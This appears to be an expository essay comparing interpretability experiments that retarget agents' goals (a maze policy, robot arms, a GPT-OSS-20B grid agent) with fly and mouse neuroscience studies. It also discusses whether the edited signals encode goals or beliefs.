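Patching can change an agent's action without redirecting it to the new target. *STAGE* (2026) reports a preliminary test on 100 examples in which the researchers patched one layer of the robot model OpenVLA with activations for a different target. The patch moved the action towards the one for the new target in only 37% of cases. On average, it changed the action by 1.135 units, not much less than the 1.290 units between the two unpatched actions, but left it 1.344 units from the action for the new target. Like the researchers in the GPT-OSS-20B study, they do not take this as proof that the model ignores the target information.

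Strengthening a signal the model already has may work better than replacing it. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) examines robot models that return to an object's training position after someone has moved the object. Amplifying a model's own response to the target raised its success rate from 16.6% to 40.8% without changing any parameters. The model must therefore have held usable information about the new position, but that information had too little influence on the arm. Amplifying the response to a different object in the same scene would be a useful control, because the arm should then reach for that object instead.

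## The same tests in animal brains

An animal walking towards its goal is usually facing it, so a neuron that signals the goal's direction is hard to tell from one that signals which way the animal is facing. Researchers studying fruit flies have separated the two signals and then moved the goal signal to see whether the fly followed. The goal in these experiments is a compass direction, such as north-east, rather than a place, so it doesn't specify how far to walk or where to stop.

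### Separating the goal from the heading

Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, held flies in place on a small ball floating on air. A screen around the fly showed one bright bar, which moved as the fly turned the ball, much as the sun shifts in view when a walker turns. A fly in this setup often keeps a steady course relative to the bar for hundreds of body lengths. Each fly picks its own course, so researchers have to infer the goal from the fly's behaviour.

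The researchers recorded two groups of neurons. The EPG neurons are the fly's compass. At any moment a few neighbouring EPG neurons are the most active, and this peak of activity moves around the group as the fly turns. The FC2 neurons lie in a strip of the brain called the fan-shaped body, and their peak of activity moves left and right along it. Over whole recordings, both peaks followed the position of the bar, with correlations of 0.88 for EPG and 0.61 for FC2. Either a heading signal or a goal signal would follow the bar in this way.

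To distinguish them, the researchers made the bar jump by 90°, held it there for two seconds, and then gave control back to the fly. To the fly, the jump looks as if its own body has been rotated. Flies typically turned back to their old course, which suggests that the goal had stayed the same while the heading changed. On average, the compass peak moved by about 90° while the FC2 peak stayed where it was. This follows the same logic as the corridor donor whose goal stays at cell 7 while its agent moves, except that here the researchers only observed the signal and did not copy it.

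The main analysis used 7% of the trials, partly because the researchers required the fly to have been holding a course and to return to it afterwards. These requirements are reasonable when the goal can't be observed directly, but they could have excluded trials in which the FC2 peak moved and the fly set off in a new direction. When the researchers dropped both requirements, 59% of trials qualified and the results were much the same.

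The FC2 peak moved quickly at other times, which suggests it was not a slow average of the fly's recent headings, although such an average would also have stayed in place for two seconds. The recordings alone could not establish that the fly steers by the peak.

### Moving the goal signal

For the second step, Mussells Pires and colleagues gave the FC2 neurons a light-sensitive protein that activates them under laser light. They aimed the laser for 30 seconds at a time at one of two sites, about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart. If the full width covers the full circle of directions, half should correspond to about 180°. The researchers predicted from the exact sites they stimulated that the fly's two headings would differ by 173°.

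The 16 flies with the protein held headings that differed by 166° on average. Ten control flies without the protein received the same laser treatment and showed no such effect, which rules out the light and its heat as the cause.

The prediction concerns the difference between two headings because each fly's compass has its own offset from the bar. Stimulating the same site therefore sent different flies in different directions, but each fly tended to return to the same heading when the laser returned to that site. This consistency also counts against the idea that stimulation merely makes a fly hold its current course. However, the test covered only two goals per fly, so it sampled directions much more sparsely than the maze researchers' edits sampled squares.

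The fly's circuit also handles competing goals differently from the maze network, which can have active signals for a written-in target and for real cheese at the same time. Stimulating one part of the fly's FC2 strip lowered activity elsewhere, most of all in the farthest parts. Mussells Pires and colleagues suggest that active FC2 neurons inhibit the others so that only one goal direction exists at a time.

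An experimenter can control where an animal walks without having found a goal signal. *The fruit fly, Drosophila melanogaster, as a microrobotics platform* describes how researchers guided freely walking flies to arbitrary places by stimulating their smell neurons. They painted one antenna to let through only red light and the other only blue, so the colour of the light determined which way the fly turned. The researchers were therefore controlling the turns themselves, whereas FC2 stimulation sets only a direction and the fly makes whatever turns it needs to reach and hold it.

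Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, did the reverse, shifting the compass and leaving the goal alone. They briefly activated neurons that feed the compass, so that its peak jumped as if the fly had turned. If the fly steers by comparing its heading with a goal, it should make a real turn to cancel the false one. In 40% of trials the fly turned so that the compass peak returned to where it had been, and these turns tended to take the shorter route back.

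### How the fly compares heading with goal

The comparison appears to take place in the fly's 24 PFL3 neurons. They receive the compass signal in one part of the brain and input from FC2 neurons in another. Half of them send output to neurons that control steering on the left side of the brain, and half to those on the right.

Mussells Pires and colleagues recorded from individual PFL3 neurons and found that their firing depended on both heading and goal. They modelled the firing rate as

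r = f(cos(H − H_pref) + d cos(G − G_pref))

where H is the fly's heading, G is its goal direction, H_pref and G_pref are the heading and goal to which the neuron responds most, and d is the relative strength of the goal input. The function f is non-linear, rising more steeply as its input grows. The model explained 95% of the variation in averaged firing rates, but only about 30% of the variation from moment to moment.

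A simplified version shows how this produces a turn. Suppose there are N pairs of neurons, with preferred goals spread evenly around the circle. Within each pair, the left neuron prefers a heading that lies an angle s to the right of the preferred goal, and the right neuron prefers one the same angle to the left. If f simply squares its input, and angles increase clockwise, adding up each side gives

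left total − right total = 2Nd sin(s) sin(H − G)

When the fly faces its goal, the difference in activity between the left and right sides is zero. When the fly faces to the right of the goal, the left side is more active and the fly turns left. The function f must be non-linear, because otherwise the goal terms would add up to the same amount on both sides and cancel out.

The formula also gives zero when the fly faces directly away from its goal, so a fly relying on these neurons alone could hesitate there. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, found that real flies turn quickly in that position. They attribute this to PFL2 neurons, a related group that is most active when the fly faces away from the goal. Activating these neurons made flies turn, often in an unpredictable direction. Westeinde and colleagues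 also found independently that PFL3 neurons compare the fly's heading with its goal.

Stimulating PFL3 neurons on one side for two seconds made flies turn towards that side. As a control, Mussells Pires and colleagues strongly activated PFL1 neurons, which look similar but have different connections. This did not change the flies' turning. The swaps between mazes had no such control matched in strength.

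Holding a goal direction fixed should make the fly turn until it faces that way and then stop, as the flies did over 30 seconds of FC2 stimulation, whereas holding a command to turn left should keep it turning. This difference resembles the one between units A and B in the corridor.

### Silencing part of the circuit

To test whether flies need PFL3 neurons, Mussells Pires and colleagues used a toxin to block the output of about 10 of the 24, which were all their genetic method reached. A fly could still hold many courses with the remaining neurons, so the researchers designed a task that required each fly to hold six different directions. Air blew from one direction for 30 seconds, and the fly turned to face it. The researchers then switched off the air and virtually rotated the fly by 180°. Intact flies usually turned back to the direction the air had come from, which they now had to remember.

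Flies with silenced PFL3 neurons managed between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer directions than controls, depending on the comparison. This deficit is small but about what the model predicts for the loss of 7 to 17 neurons. The strongest evidence came from one genetic line with one toxin, a combination the researchers tested twice. Another line and another way of blocking the neurons gave effects in the same direction, but these were weaker and could be explained by chance. The flies with the toxin were slightly worse at facing the wind while it was blowing, so part of their deficit might not have involved memory. But the deficit remained when the researchers compared only flies that had faced the wind about equally well.

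Silencing the compass neurons had a clearer effect. These flies still faced the wind while it blew but did not return to that direction afterwards. A fly evidently needs the compass to follow a direction it has to remember, but not one it currently senses.

These results don't establish that FC2 neurons store the goal. Mussells Pires and colleagues saw the peak of FC2 activity drift at times while the fly's longer-term course seemed unchanged, and they suggest that the memory of the goal might lie in the strengths of the connections to these neurons. Westeinde and colleagues point out that dozens of other cell types in the fan-shaped body have anatomy suited to representing a goal.

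### A target the fly cannot smell

Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) studied FC2 neurons while flies followed a smell, in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*. Flies walked in the dark in a steady wind, and the researchers added the odour of cider vinegar whenever the fly's virtual position was inside a long corridor. The flies followed one edge of the corridor, repeatedly leaving the odour and coming back. Some wandered hundreds of millimetres away through clean air and returned by a fairly direct route.

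During these excursions, the flies had no sensory cue to the odour's location. The wind gave them a reference direction, but they could also follow corridors at 45° or 90° to it. When the researchers removed a corridor while the fly was outside, the fly kept heading in the direction that had previously led back to the edge, even far past where the edge had been, and did not search around the spot where it had last met the odour. Flies could also follow a corridor that jumped 20 mm further away every time they left it. Siliciano and colleagues conclude that flies store the direction back to the edge but not its distance or position.

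In six flies, the researchers recorded FC2 and compass neurons together. Before the flies encountered any odour, the two signals mostly agreed. Once they were following the edge, the FC2 signal began to point back towards it several seconds before the fly turned that way, while the compass kept following the fly's current heading. Silencing FC2 neurons made flies worse at returning. Silencing the compass neurons had a similar effect, and those flies often wandered off upwind, the direction flies tend to walk anyway.

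An absent target rules out a sensory explanation. In the maze network, the cheese is always in the input image, so a channel that marks a destination and a channel that merely detects cheese would be active in the same place. A fly in clean air has no odour to detect, so an FC2 signal that points to the edge must come from memory. The signal also changes before the fly turns, so it is not simply a record of the fly's current movement. This test would not work on the maze network, which has no memory. The arena agent of Banino and colleagues came closer to meeting the test's conditions, because its goal was unmarked and it had to use a stored code to return.

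What the signal represented, however, depended on the situation. Inside the odour, the FC2 peak followed the fly's current heading, and the researchers found no sign that it represented the direction in which the fly was about to leave. Recordings made only inside the corridor would have suggested that FC2 neurons are a second compass. Their role in guiding the fly's return has also been tested less fully than their role in holding a course, because the researchers silenced the neurons here but did not move their signal. If the neurons do guide the return, stimulating a different part of the strip during an excursion should send the fly in the wrong direction.

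The absence of the target does not show whether this memory is a goal. A record of where the odour was could guide the fly's return without being a goal. Distinguishing the two requires other methods, such as devaluation experiments, which change how much an animal wants something.

### A remembered place in the mouse

The closest experiment on places concerns place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that are active when an animal is in a particular location. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) trained mice to run along a two-metre virtual track. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to stop in an unmarked stretch near the end, wait three seconds and lick at least three times. More than ten licks elsewhere ended the trial.

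Distinctive patterns along the track allowed the mouse to learn where this reward zone was. The researchers recorded about 600 neurons per session and identified those active in the reward zone and those active near the start. Each time the mouse passed the 105 cm point, well short of the reward zone at 160 cm, they used a laser to activate one chosen group for about a second. The table gives the changes relative to each mouse's earlier behaviour.

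| Neurons activated at 105 cm | Licking at that point | Time spent beyond the reward zone |
|---|---|---|
| Place cells for the reward zone | Increased | Decreased |
| Place cells for the start zone | No increase | Increased |
| Neurons that were not place cells | No increase | No significant change |
| None | No increase | No significant change |

On average, only about 15 reward-zone cells responded to the laser, yet the mice began licking as they normally would in the reward zone. The third row is a strong control because the laser activated more neurons in that group than in the others. The laser also activated the cells less strongly than they fire naturally, so the result does not depend on unusually high activity, which critics worry about with direct edits to the maze network.

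The stimulation probably changed the mouse's record of its own position, not its goal. In the corridor algorithm, the agent's move depends on G − P, the goal's position minus the agent's. Activating reward-zone cells resembles setting P equal to G, and the mouse does what it has learned to do on arrival. Activating start-zone cells resembles setting P to an earlier value, so the mouse runs as if it had further to go and overshoots. Robinson and colleagues explain the overshooting in a similar way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that activity representing a remembered place guides behaviour, but it does not identify a signal for the place the mouse is heading to.

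There are other reasons for caution. Some neurons in this region seem to represent reward itself, though Robinson and colleagues estimate that they activated only one or two of these per session. The laser probably also activated some neurons above or below the recorded layer. The mice also learned from the stimulation. In later trials they began to slow down before the 105 cm point, and afterwards many place cells were active at different locations, including cells the researchers had not targeted.

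### What each kind of experiment can do

That last problem does not arise in a trained network, because its parameters stay fixed while researchers edit its activations. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists this among several advantages of studying artificial networks. Researchers can record every neuron's response to any number of inputs without noise, read the strength of every connection, change any activation, and return to the same network later. *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience* (Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko, 2022) likewise contrasts full access to a model's components with researchers' limited access to a brain.

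Full access to a network doesn't guarantee a better explanation of how it works. The fly researchers used a wiring diagram to work out the preferred heading and goal of each PFL3 neuron, and the resulting model predicted how the two sides' activity would vary with the fly's heading. Mini and colleagues had every weight of the maze network but did not trace how later layers turn the activity of the cheese-tracking channels into a move.

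The largest practical difference is that researchers can copy a complete pattern of activations from one run of a network into another, which makes the same-goal test possible, whereas in the fly they can excite or silence neurons at a chosen site but cannot reproduce a recorded pattern neuron by neuron. The virtual rotations are a partial substitute because they show that the FC2 peak does not move when the heading changes. But the strength of the FC2 signal also varied with how fast the fly was walking and turning. A same-goal swap would show whether those variations affect steering, and without one the specificity of the FC2 signal remains untested.

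Tools for studying brains can have side effects. Siliciano and colleagues note that heat from the imaging laser makes flies walk straighter, which is one reason control animals matter so much in this work.

Repeating a test exactly is also harder in animals. A researcher can run the maze network twice from an identical state, once with an edit and once without, so any difference must come from the edit. A fly is never in the same state twice, so researchers have to average over trials and animals. Longer experiments should help. Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (*Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, 2025) kept flies walking in virtual reality for a week or more and applied a virtual rotation every hour. Flies repeatedly corrected for the rotations and resumed the same course after a night of darkness. But only 26 of the 81 flies in the main experiment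 survived for seven days, and the researchers measured behaviour without recording neurons.

Findings are easier to retest in flies than in maze networks. Every fly has FC2 and PFL3 neurons, so a laboratory can test a finding on new animals without searching for the circuit again. If researchers trained a maze network from a different random starting point, they would have to search for the cheese-tracking channels again, because its channel 55 would not correspond to channel 55 in the original network.

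## A goal, or a belief about where an object is

When editing an agent's activations makes it walk to a square, the agent may want to be at that square, or it may want something else, such as cheese, and mistakenly believe the cheese is there. A reader raised this objection in the comments on the forum post by Mini and colleagues, who had described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". The reader thought the channel was at least as likely to encode a belief about where the cheese is. When someone moves the cheese, an agent should update its record of the cheese's location but still want cheese. The high values in channel 55 move when the cheese does, as such a record would.

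The words "belief" and "want" need not imply that the network has a mind. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a thermostat, which represents the current temperature as 60 degrees, say, and has a goal of 70. Both are simple physical states, but they affect the heating differently. Warming the sensor until it reads 75 turns the heating off, and so does turning the dial down to 50. If the room then cools to 45, the heating comes back on with the dial at 50 but stays off with the sensor held at 75. The dispute is about whether channel 55 is more like the sensor or the dial.

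### The argument step by step

The case for treating the cheese-tracking channels as part of a goal has three premises:

1. Changing the activations of these channels changes where the mouse goes.
2. The change works through the location that the channels carry.
3. A location that steers the mouse in this way is part of what the mouse wants, and not just part of what it takes to be true.

Retargeting supports the first premise, and resampling partly supports the second. Neither tests the third, as a simple model shows. Let b(s) be 1 if the network registers cheese at square s and 0 otherwise, and let v be what cheese is worth to the agent. The pull of the square is then

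u(s) = v × b(s)

The objection is that channel 55 belongs to b, a record of where the cheese is, and not to u, a record of where it is worth going. In this game v is always positive, because cheese always earns +10. Raising b at a square therefore raises u there too, and the mouse walks to the square whether the experimenter changed b or u. Resampling cannot separate them either, because b and u both stay the same if the donor has the cheese in the same place, and both change if it has the cheese elsewhere.

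After retargeting, the mouse often walks competently to the marked square, so later layers evidently use the location as a destination. This rules out an alternative that Mini and colleagues point out, that the network could have used the cheese's location only to work out where the top-right corner is. In that case, conflicting signals in different channels might have badly damaged the mouse's navigation. But a belief about where to find something desirable would supply a destination equally well.

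In other networks, the same kind of experiment seems to change a belief. Chalmers discusses a network that plays the board game Othello. Probes can read the state of the board from its activations. When researchers replace the activity for a black tile on one square with the activity for a white tile, the network makes moves that suit a white tile there. Chalmers treats this as evidence that the network models the board. It would be odd to conclude that the network now wants a white tile there.

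### What the edited layer can represent

The design of the maze network favours the reader's interpretation. Activations in the edited layer depend only on nearby parts of the picture. Two large mazes can therefore look identical around the cheese but differ far away, so that the mouse pursues the cheese in one and ignores it in the other. The activations around the cheese would be the same in both mazes, but they would have to differ if they marked where the mouse was heading. The network can choose between distant cheese and the corner only in later layers, after it has combined information from the whole picture.

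Another reader suggested using the cheese vector to find where the network starts to plan its moves. Subtracting the cheese from the input picture would trivially make the mouse behave as if there were no cheese. The reader expected subtraction in later layers to have much the same effect as long as the network is still mostly decoding the picture. The layer where this stops working would then be the one where planning has started.

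The method could also fail there for a less interesting reason. In later layers, more activations depend on both the mouse and the cheese, so a vector calculated on the starting square becomes less accurate. Recalculating it at every square would fix this, but the subtraction would then succeed in every layer by arithmetic alone.

### The team's replies

Replying to the original objection, Peli Grietzer wrote that different channels carrying the cheese's location, such as 42 and 88, seem to start different computations, each of which encourages the mouse to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. Grietzer called each channel a "perceptual gate" to one of these computations. The post contains some evidence for this. Editing channel 42 affects only certain parts of the maze, and Ulisse Mini found signs that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently, using integrated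 gradients, a method that estimates how much each activation contributes to an output.

The reply reflects shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner proposed as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre CHAI, describes values as influences on decisions that form through rewarding events and become active in particular contexts. If a friend's smile is rewarding, for example, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. The maze team therefore expected to find several goals, each made of smaller parts that researchers could influence separately.

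However, a record of a location can be used in different ways without being a goal. Someone who believes it is raining might close a window at home and open an umbrella outside, but the belief is still not a desire. Grietzer's description also places the conditions for pursuing cheese in the computations that the channels start, so the channels themselves could be perceptual.

Another member of the team replied that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is counts as changing its motivation. They defined a cheese-seeking motivation as a part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target area, where the target follows the cheese if there is any. They added that motivation must ultimately reduce to simple operations that are not themselves motivational. The first examples will probably seem strange, because people will look at a component and think it only represents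 where the cheese is.

The point about reduction is correct, but it also applies to beliefs. A thermostat's sensor and dial are both plain mechanisms, and it still makes sense to ask which one measures the temperature and which one sets the target. The definition is also so broad that it would arguably make the input picture part of the mouse's motivation, since the picture's yellow pixels attract the mouse to an area that moves with the cheese.

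### Control of a more capable agent

The reader accepted that motivation reduces to simple parts and that editing a belief can change where an agent goes, but did not expect such edits to reliably control an agent that makes complicated plans. For example, no particular state of the agent's world model would reliably make it put all the red balls in a blue basket in every environment. The reader would reserve the word "values" for parts of an agent that allow this kind of control. The classic example is a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, though agents trained by reinforcement learning might not have one.

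Suppose a delivery robot has a parcel for Anna. Changing its record of her address may send it to the wrong house. A more capable robot might phone her first, discover the error and deliver the parcel correctly. Changing the recipient to Ben would redirect both robots, and the more capable one would be better at finding him.

The team member agreed that editing beliefs would not provide this kind of control. Retargeting very advanced AI did not seem practical either, and the team member was more interested in how learned motivations are structured and what this implies for training.

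The exchange ended there, but the reader's criterion also applies to the maze. A change to the mouse's goal should have a single description that holds in every maze. Editing channel 55 requires the experimenter to choose a square each time, and subtracting a cheese vector hides cheese only around one place. Zeroing all the cheese-tracking channels would have the same description everywhere, but it might just blind the mouse to cheese. An edit that made the mouse avoid cheese, wherever the cheese was, would be much better evidence of a changed goal, because blindness to cheese can't explain avoiding it.

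### Changing what the outcome is worth

Animal psychologists face a similar problem. A rat that runs to where it has often found water may be pursuing water or repeating a habit. By a standard associated with Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, behaviour is goal-directed if it changes when its outcome loses value. Abel and Ho (2026) give the reasoning behind such tests in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. Goals combine flexibly with knowledge about the world, so an animal with a goal should adjust its behaviour to new information, whereas a habitual behaviour would continue unchanged.

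In their example, an experimenter moves the water in a maze, and a rat that soon stops visiting the old place shows evidence of a goal. This rules out a rigid habit but does not quite isolate value, because the rat wants water throughout and only its information about where the water is changes. For the dispute about channel 55, the experimenter should leave the water in place and let the rat drink its fill beforehand. The rat then has no reason to think that the water has moved, so if it stops running there, it probably values the water less.

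The maze network has no thirst and no memory, so the input picture would have to indicate what the cheese is worth. A researcher could train a new network in mazes where cheese earns +10 if the walls are blue and −10 if they are red. An exit with a small reward would give the mouse somewhere else to go, and loops in the maze would give it two routes to the exit, one of them past the cheese. Wall colour is a suitable cue because it is visible everywhere, so even an early layer could combine it with the cheese's location.

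The table gives the predicted results of intervening on a suspected circuit in this network. In the first and third rows, the maze walls are red, so the mouse normally avoids the cheese.

| Intervention | If the circuit records where the cheese is | If it marks a place to approach | If it records only what cheese is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap from a blue maze with the cheese in the same place | Mouse still avoids the cheese | Mouse approaches the cheese | Mouse approaches the cheese |
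| Swap between two blue mazes with the cheese in different places | Mouse goes to the new place | Mouse goes to the new place | Behaviour stays the same |
| Write a high value at an empty square | Mouse avoids the square | Mouse approaches the square | No square becomes special |

The middle row corresponds to the experiments on the original network, which cannot show whether the circuit records where the cheese is or represents a place to approach. The other two rows can distinguish these possibilities, because in them the same location requires opposite behaviour.

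The design would also clarify Betley's results for channel 121, which promotes going up. According to *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, when the channel's activations sum to more than 30 in mazes like the training ones, the path to the cheese almost certainly leads up, but this does not hold in other mazes. The channel might represent a belief that the path to the cheese leads up, which is sometimes false, or an urge to go up. If the cheese were harmful, a belief should make the mouse avoid going up, but an urge should still make it go up.

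The network might learn to treat cheese in a blue maze and cheese in a red maze as two different objects, each with its own channels. A channel that detected only cheese in blue mazes would seem to represent a place to approach, but it might still only record where an object is. The network would also have practised avoiding cheese in red mazes, whereas the rat has never practised staying away from water after drinking its fill.

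A closer equivalent of the animal test would start with a network that has always been rewarded for reaching cheese. The researcher would briefly retrain it with harmful cheese, but only in tiny mazes where the mouse starts next to the cheese, and then test it in large ones. If the mouse now avoided distant cheese while the cheese-tracking channels responded exactly as before, the channels would record the cheese's location, and the change in the cheese's value would have to be in later layers. If the channels had changed too, the result would be harder to interpret, because retraining might have altered how the network detects cheese.

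None of the experiments on the maze network changed the value of the cheese. The robot study with pairs of household objects came closer. The signal that redirected the arm changed with the requested object even when both objects stayed in place, so it encoded more than the objects' locations. But the robot had an object to reach for in every trial, and no object became something to avoid.

Abel and Ho's account suggests another test, based on how goals combine. They imagine a rat that wants a large cheese and a small blue one on one occasion, and the large cheese and a small pink one on another. Averaging the two routes might take the rat straight to the large cheese without collecting either small one, while combining the two goals would make it collect all three. A researcher could write two targets into an agent such as the one trained on Heist, which has to collect several objects, and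 check whether it plans a route through both. The maze mouse would be a poor subject because its episodes end at the first piece of cheese.

### What having a goal requires

Philosophers usually treat belief and desire as different attitudes that can have the same content. Chalmers stresses how much the difference matters for safety. An AI system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal, even though both represent a war. A method that identifies only the content of a representation would miss this difference.

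Chalmers notes that theories of what an internal state represents often rely, as Geiger, Harding and Icard do, on the information the state carries and how the system uses it. Channel 55 meets both conditions to some extent, but this doesn't determine whether the channel encodes a belief or a desire. Chalmers also notes that probing doesn't obviously extend to goals. Researchers need to know the right answers to train a probe, and although they know where the cheese is in every picture, they have no independent record of what the mouse wants.

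A common principle is that a system desires an outcome, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Under this principle, the retargeted mouse's walk fits two descriptions. The mouse might want cheese and believe that there is cheese at the marked square, or it might want to be at that square and have no false belief.

A formal measure of goal-directedness has the same difficulty. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that attributing goals to a system is justified if it helps predict the system's behaviour. They score a decision by how well one can predict it by assuming that it maximises a given utility. Random moves score lowest, and uniquely optimal moves score highest.

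Under this measure, a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. If Mini and colleagues remove the cheese and redirect the mouse to a marked square, the score for "get cheese" must therefore be zero, while the score for "reach the marked square" may be high. The measure would register a new goal even if the edit had only given the mouse a false belief about where the cheese was. It can describe the mouse's behaviour, but it was not designed to identify which internal state had changed.

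Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, such measures show how well a particular model fits a system, and several models may fit equally well. They give the example of a mouse looking for cheese, whose goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Each description can be made more specific without limit. A mouse could also learn to search for cheese while registering only that it is searching for something yellow. This could easily be true of the maze network, whose training did not require it to distinguish cheese from other yellow things.

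Rajcic and Søgaard also object to looking for goals inside a system, because different systems can pursue the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. But separately trained networks can store the same solution in different weights, so this result has little bearing on whether researchers can find a goal in one network by changing its activations and watching what it does.

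Their doubts about precise descriptions are harder to answer. Experiments on the maze network can't establish that its goal is cheese rather than yellow things unless they include other yellow things. The test with harmful cheese can favour one of two explanations without a complete description of what the mouse wants, because the two explanations predict opposite movements.

A third possibility is that an agent reaches a goal without representing it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) in which brain activity in mice tracked their progress through a task. They take it to show that mice can reach several possible outcomes by tracking progress, without explicitly representing each one.

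The distinction between belief and goal may also be absent from some agents. Standard reinforcement learning separates a description of the situation from the reward that evaluates it. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that in cognitive agents the two may develop together from the agent's goals, so that the goal determines which differences the agent represents. Someone who only wants to reach a park can treat all the routes there as equivalent, but someone who also wants coffee on the way has to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't.

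If this proposal applies to the maze network, the dispute about channel 55 has no definite answer. Cheese was always valuable in training, so nothing favored representing "there is cheese here" separately from "this is worth reaching". A network that sometimes had to avoid cheese would need some way to distinguish cheese to reach from cheese to avoid. But the proposal is theoretical, and the layer argument still gives some reason to call channel 55 a record of an object, because the network has not yet computed its response to distant cheese at that layer.

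### The useless key

An experiment on a language model is a harder case. Arghal and colleagues added a key to the grids that their GPT-OSS-20B agent had to cross. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key served no purpose, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key.

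In another grid, the agent had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% in a matching grid without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These figures suggest an attraction to keys but do not measure its strength well. On open ground, two of the four moves often bring an agent closer to a given square, so a large share of mistaken moves would go towards the key by chance. An agent with no interest in keys might also prefer one of the two routes for another reason. The rate at which the agent takes the same route in the grid without a key is therefore a better baseline than 50%.

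If the attraction is real, it has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have a weak goal of collecting keys, mistakenly believe that it needs the key to reach the exit, or approach keys out of something like habit. Arghal and colleagues suspect a conflict between the task in the prompt and associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. Such a conflict could produce any of the three. Accounts of goals also disagree about this case. Abel and Ho distinguish goals from desires, which may not affect behaviour, and from habits, which may not be rational. The attraction to the key competes with the assigned goal without usually overriding it, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

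Changing what the key is worth would be more informative than moving its location inside the model, because all three explanations predict that the agent would drift towards the new square. The researchers could first state in the prompt that the key does nothing in this grid. The attraction should then disappear if it came from a mistaken belief about the key's use. If it remained, they could add that picking up the key ends the game in failure. An agent that weighed a liking for keys against its main goal should then stay away, while a habit would keep drawing it towards the key. Because mentioning the key might draw the model's attention to it, the researchers would also need a control prompt that mentions the key without saying what it is worth.
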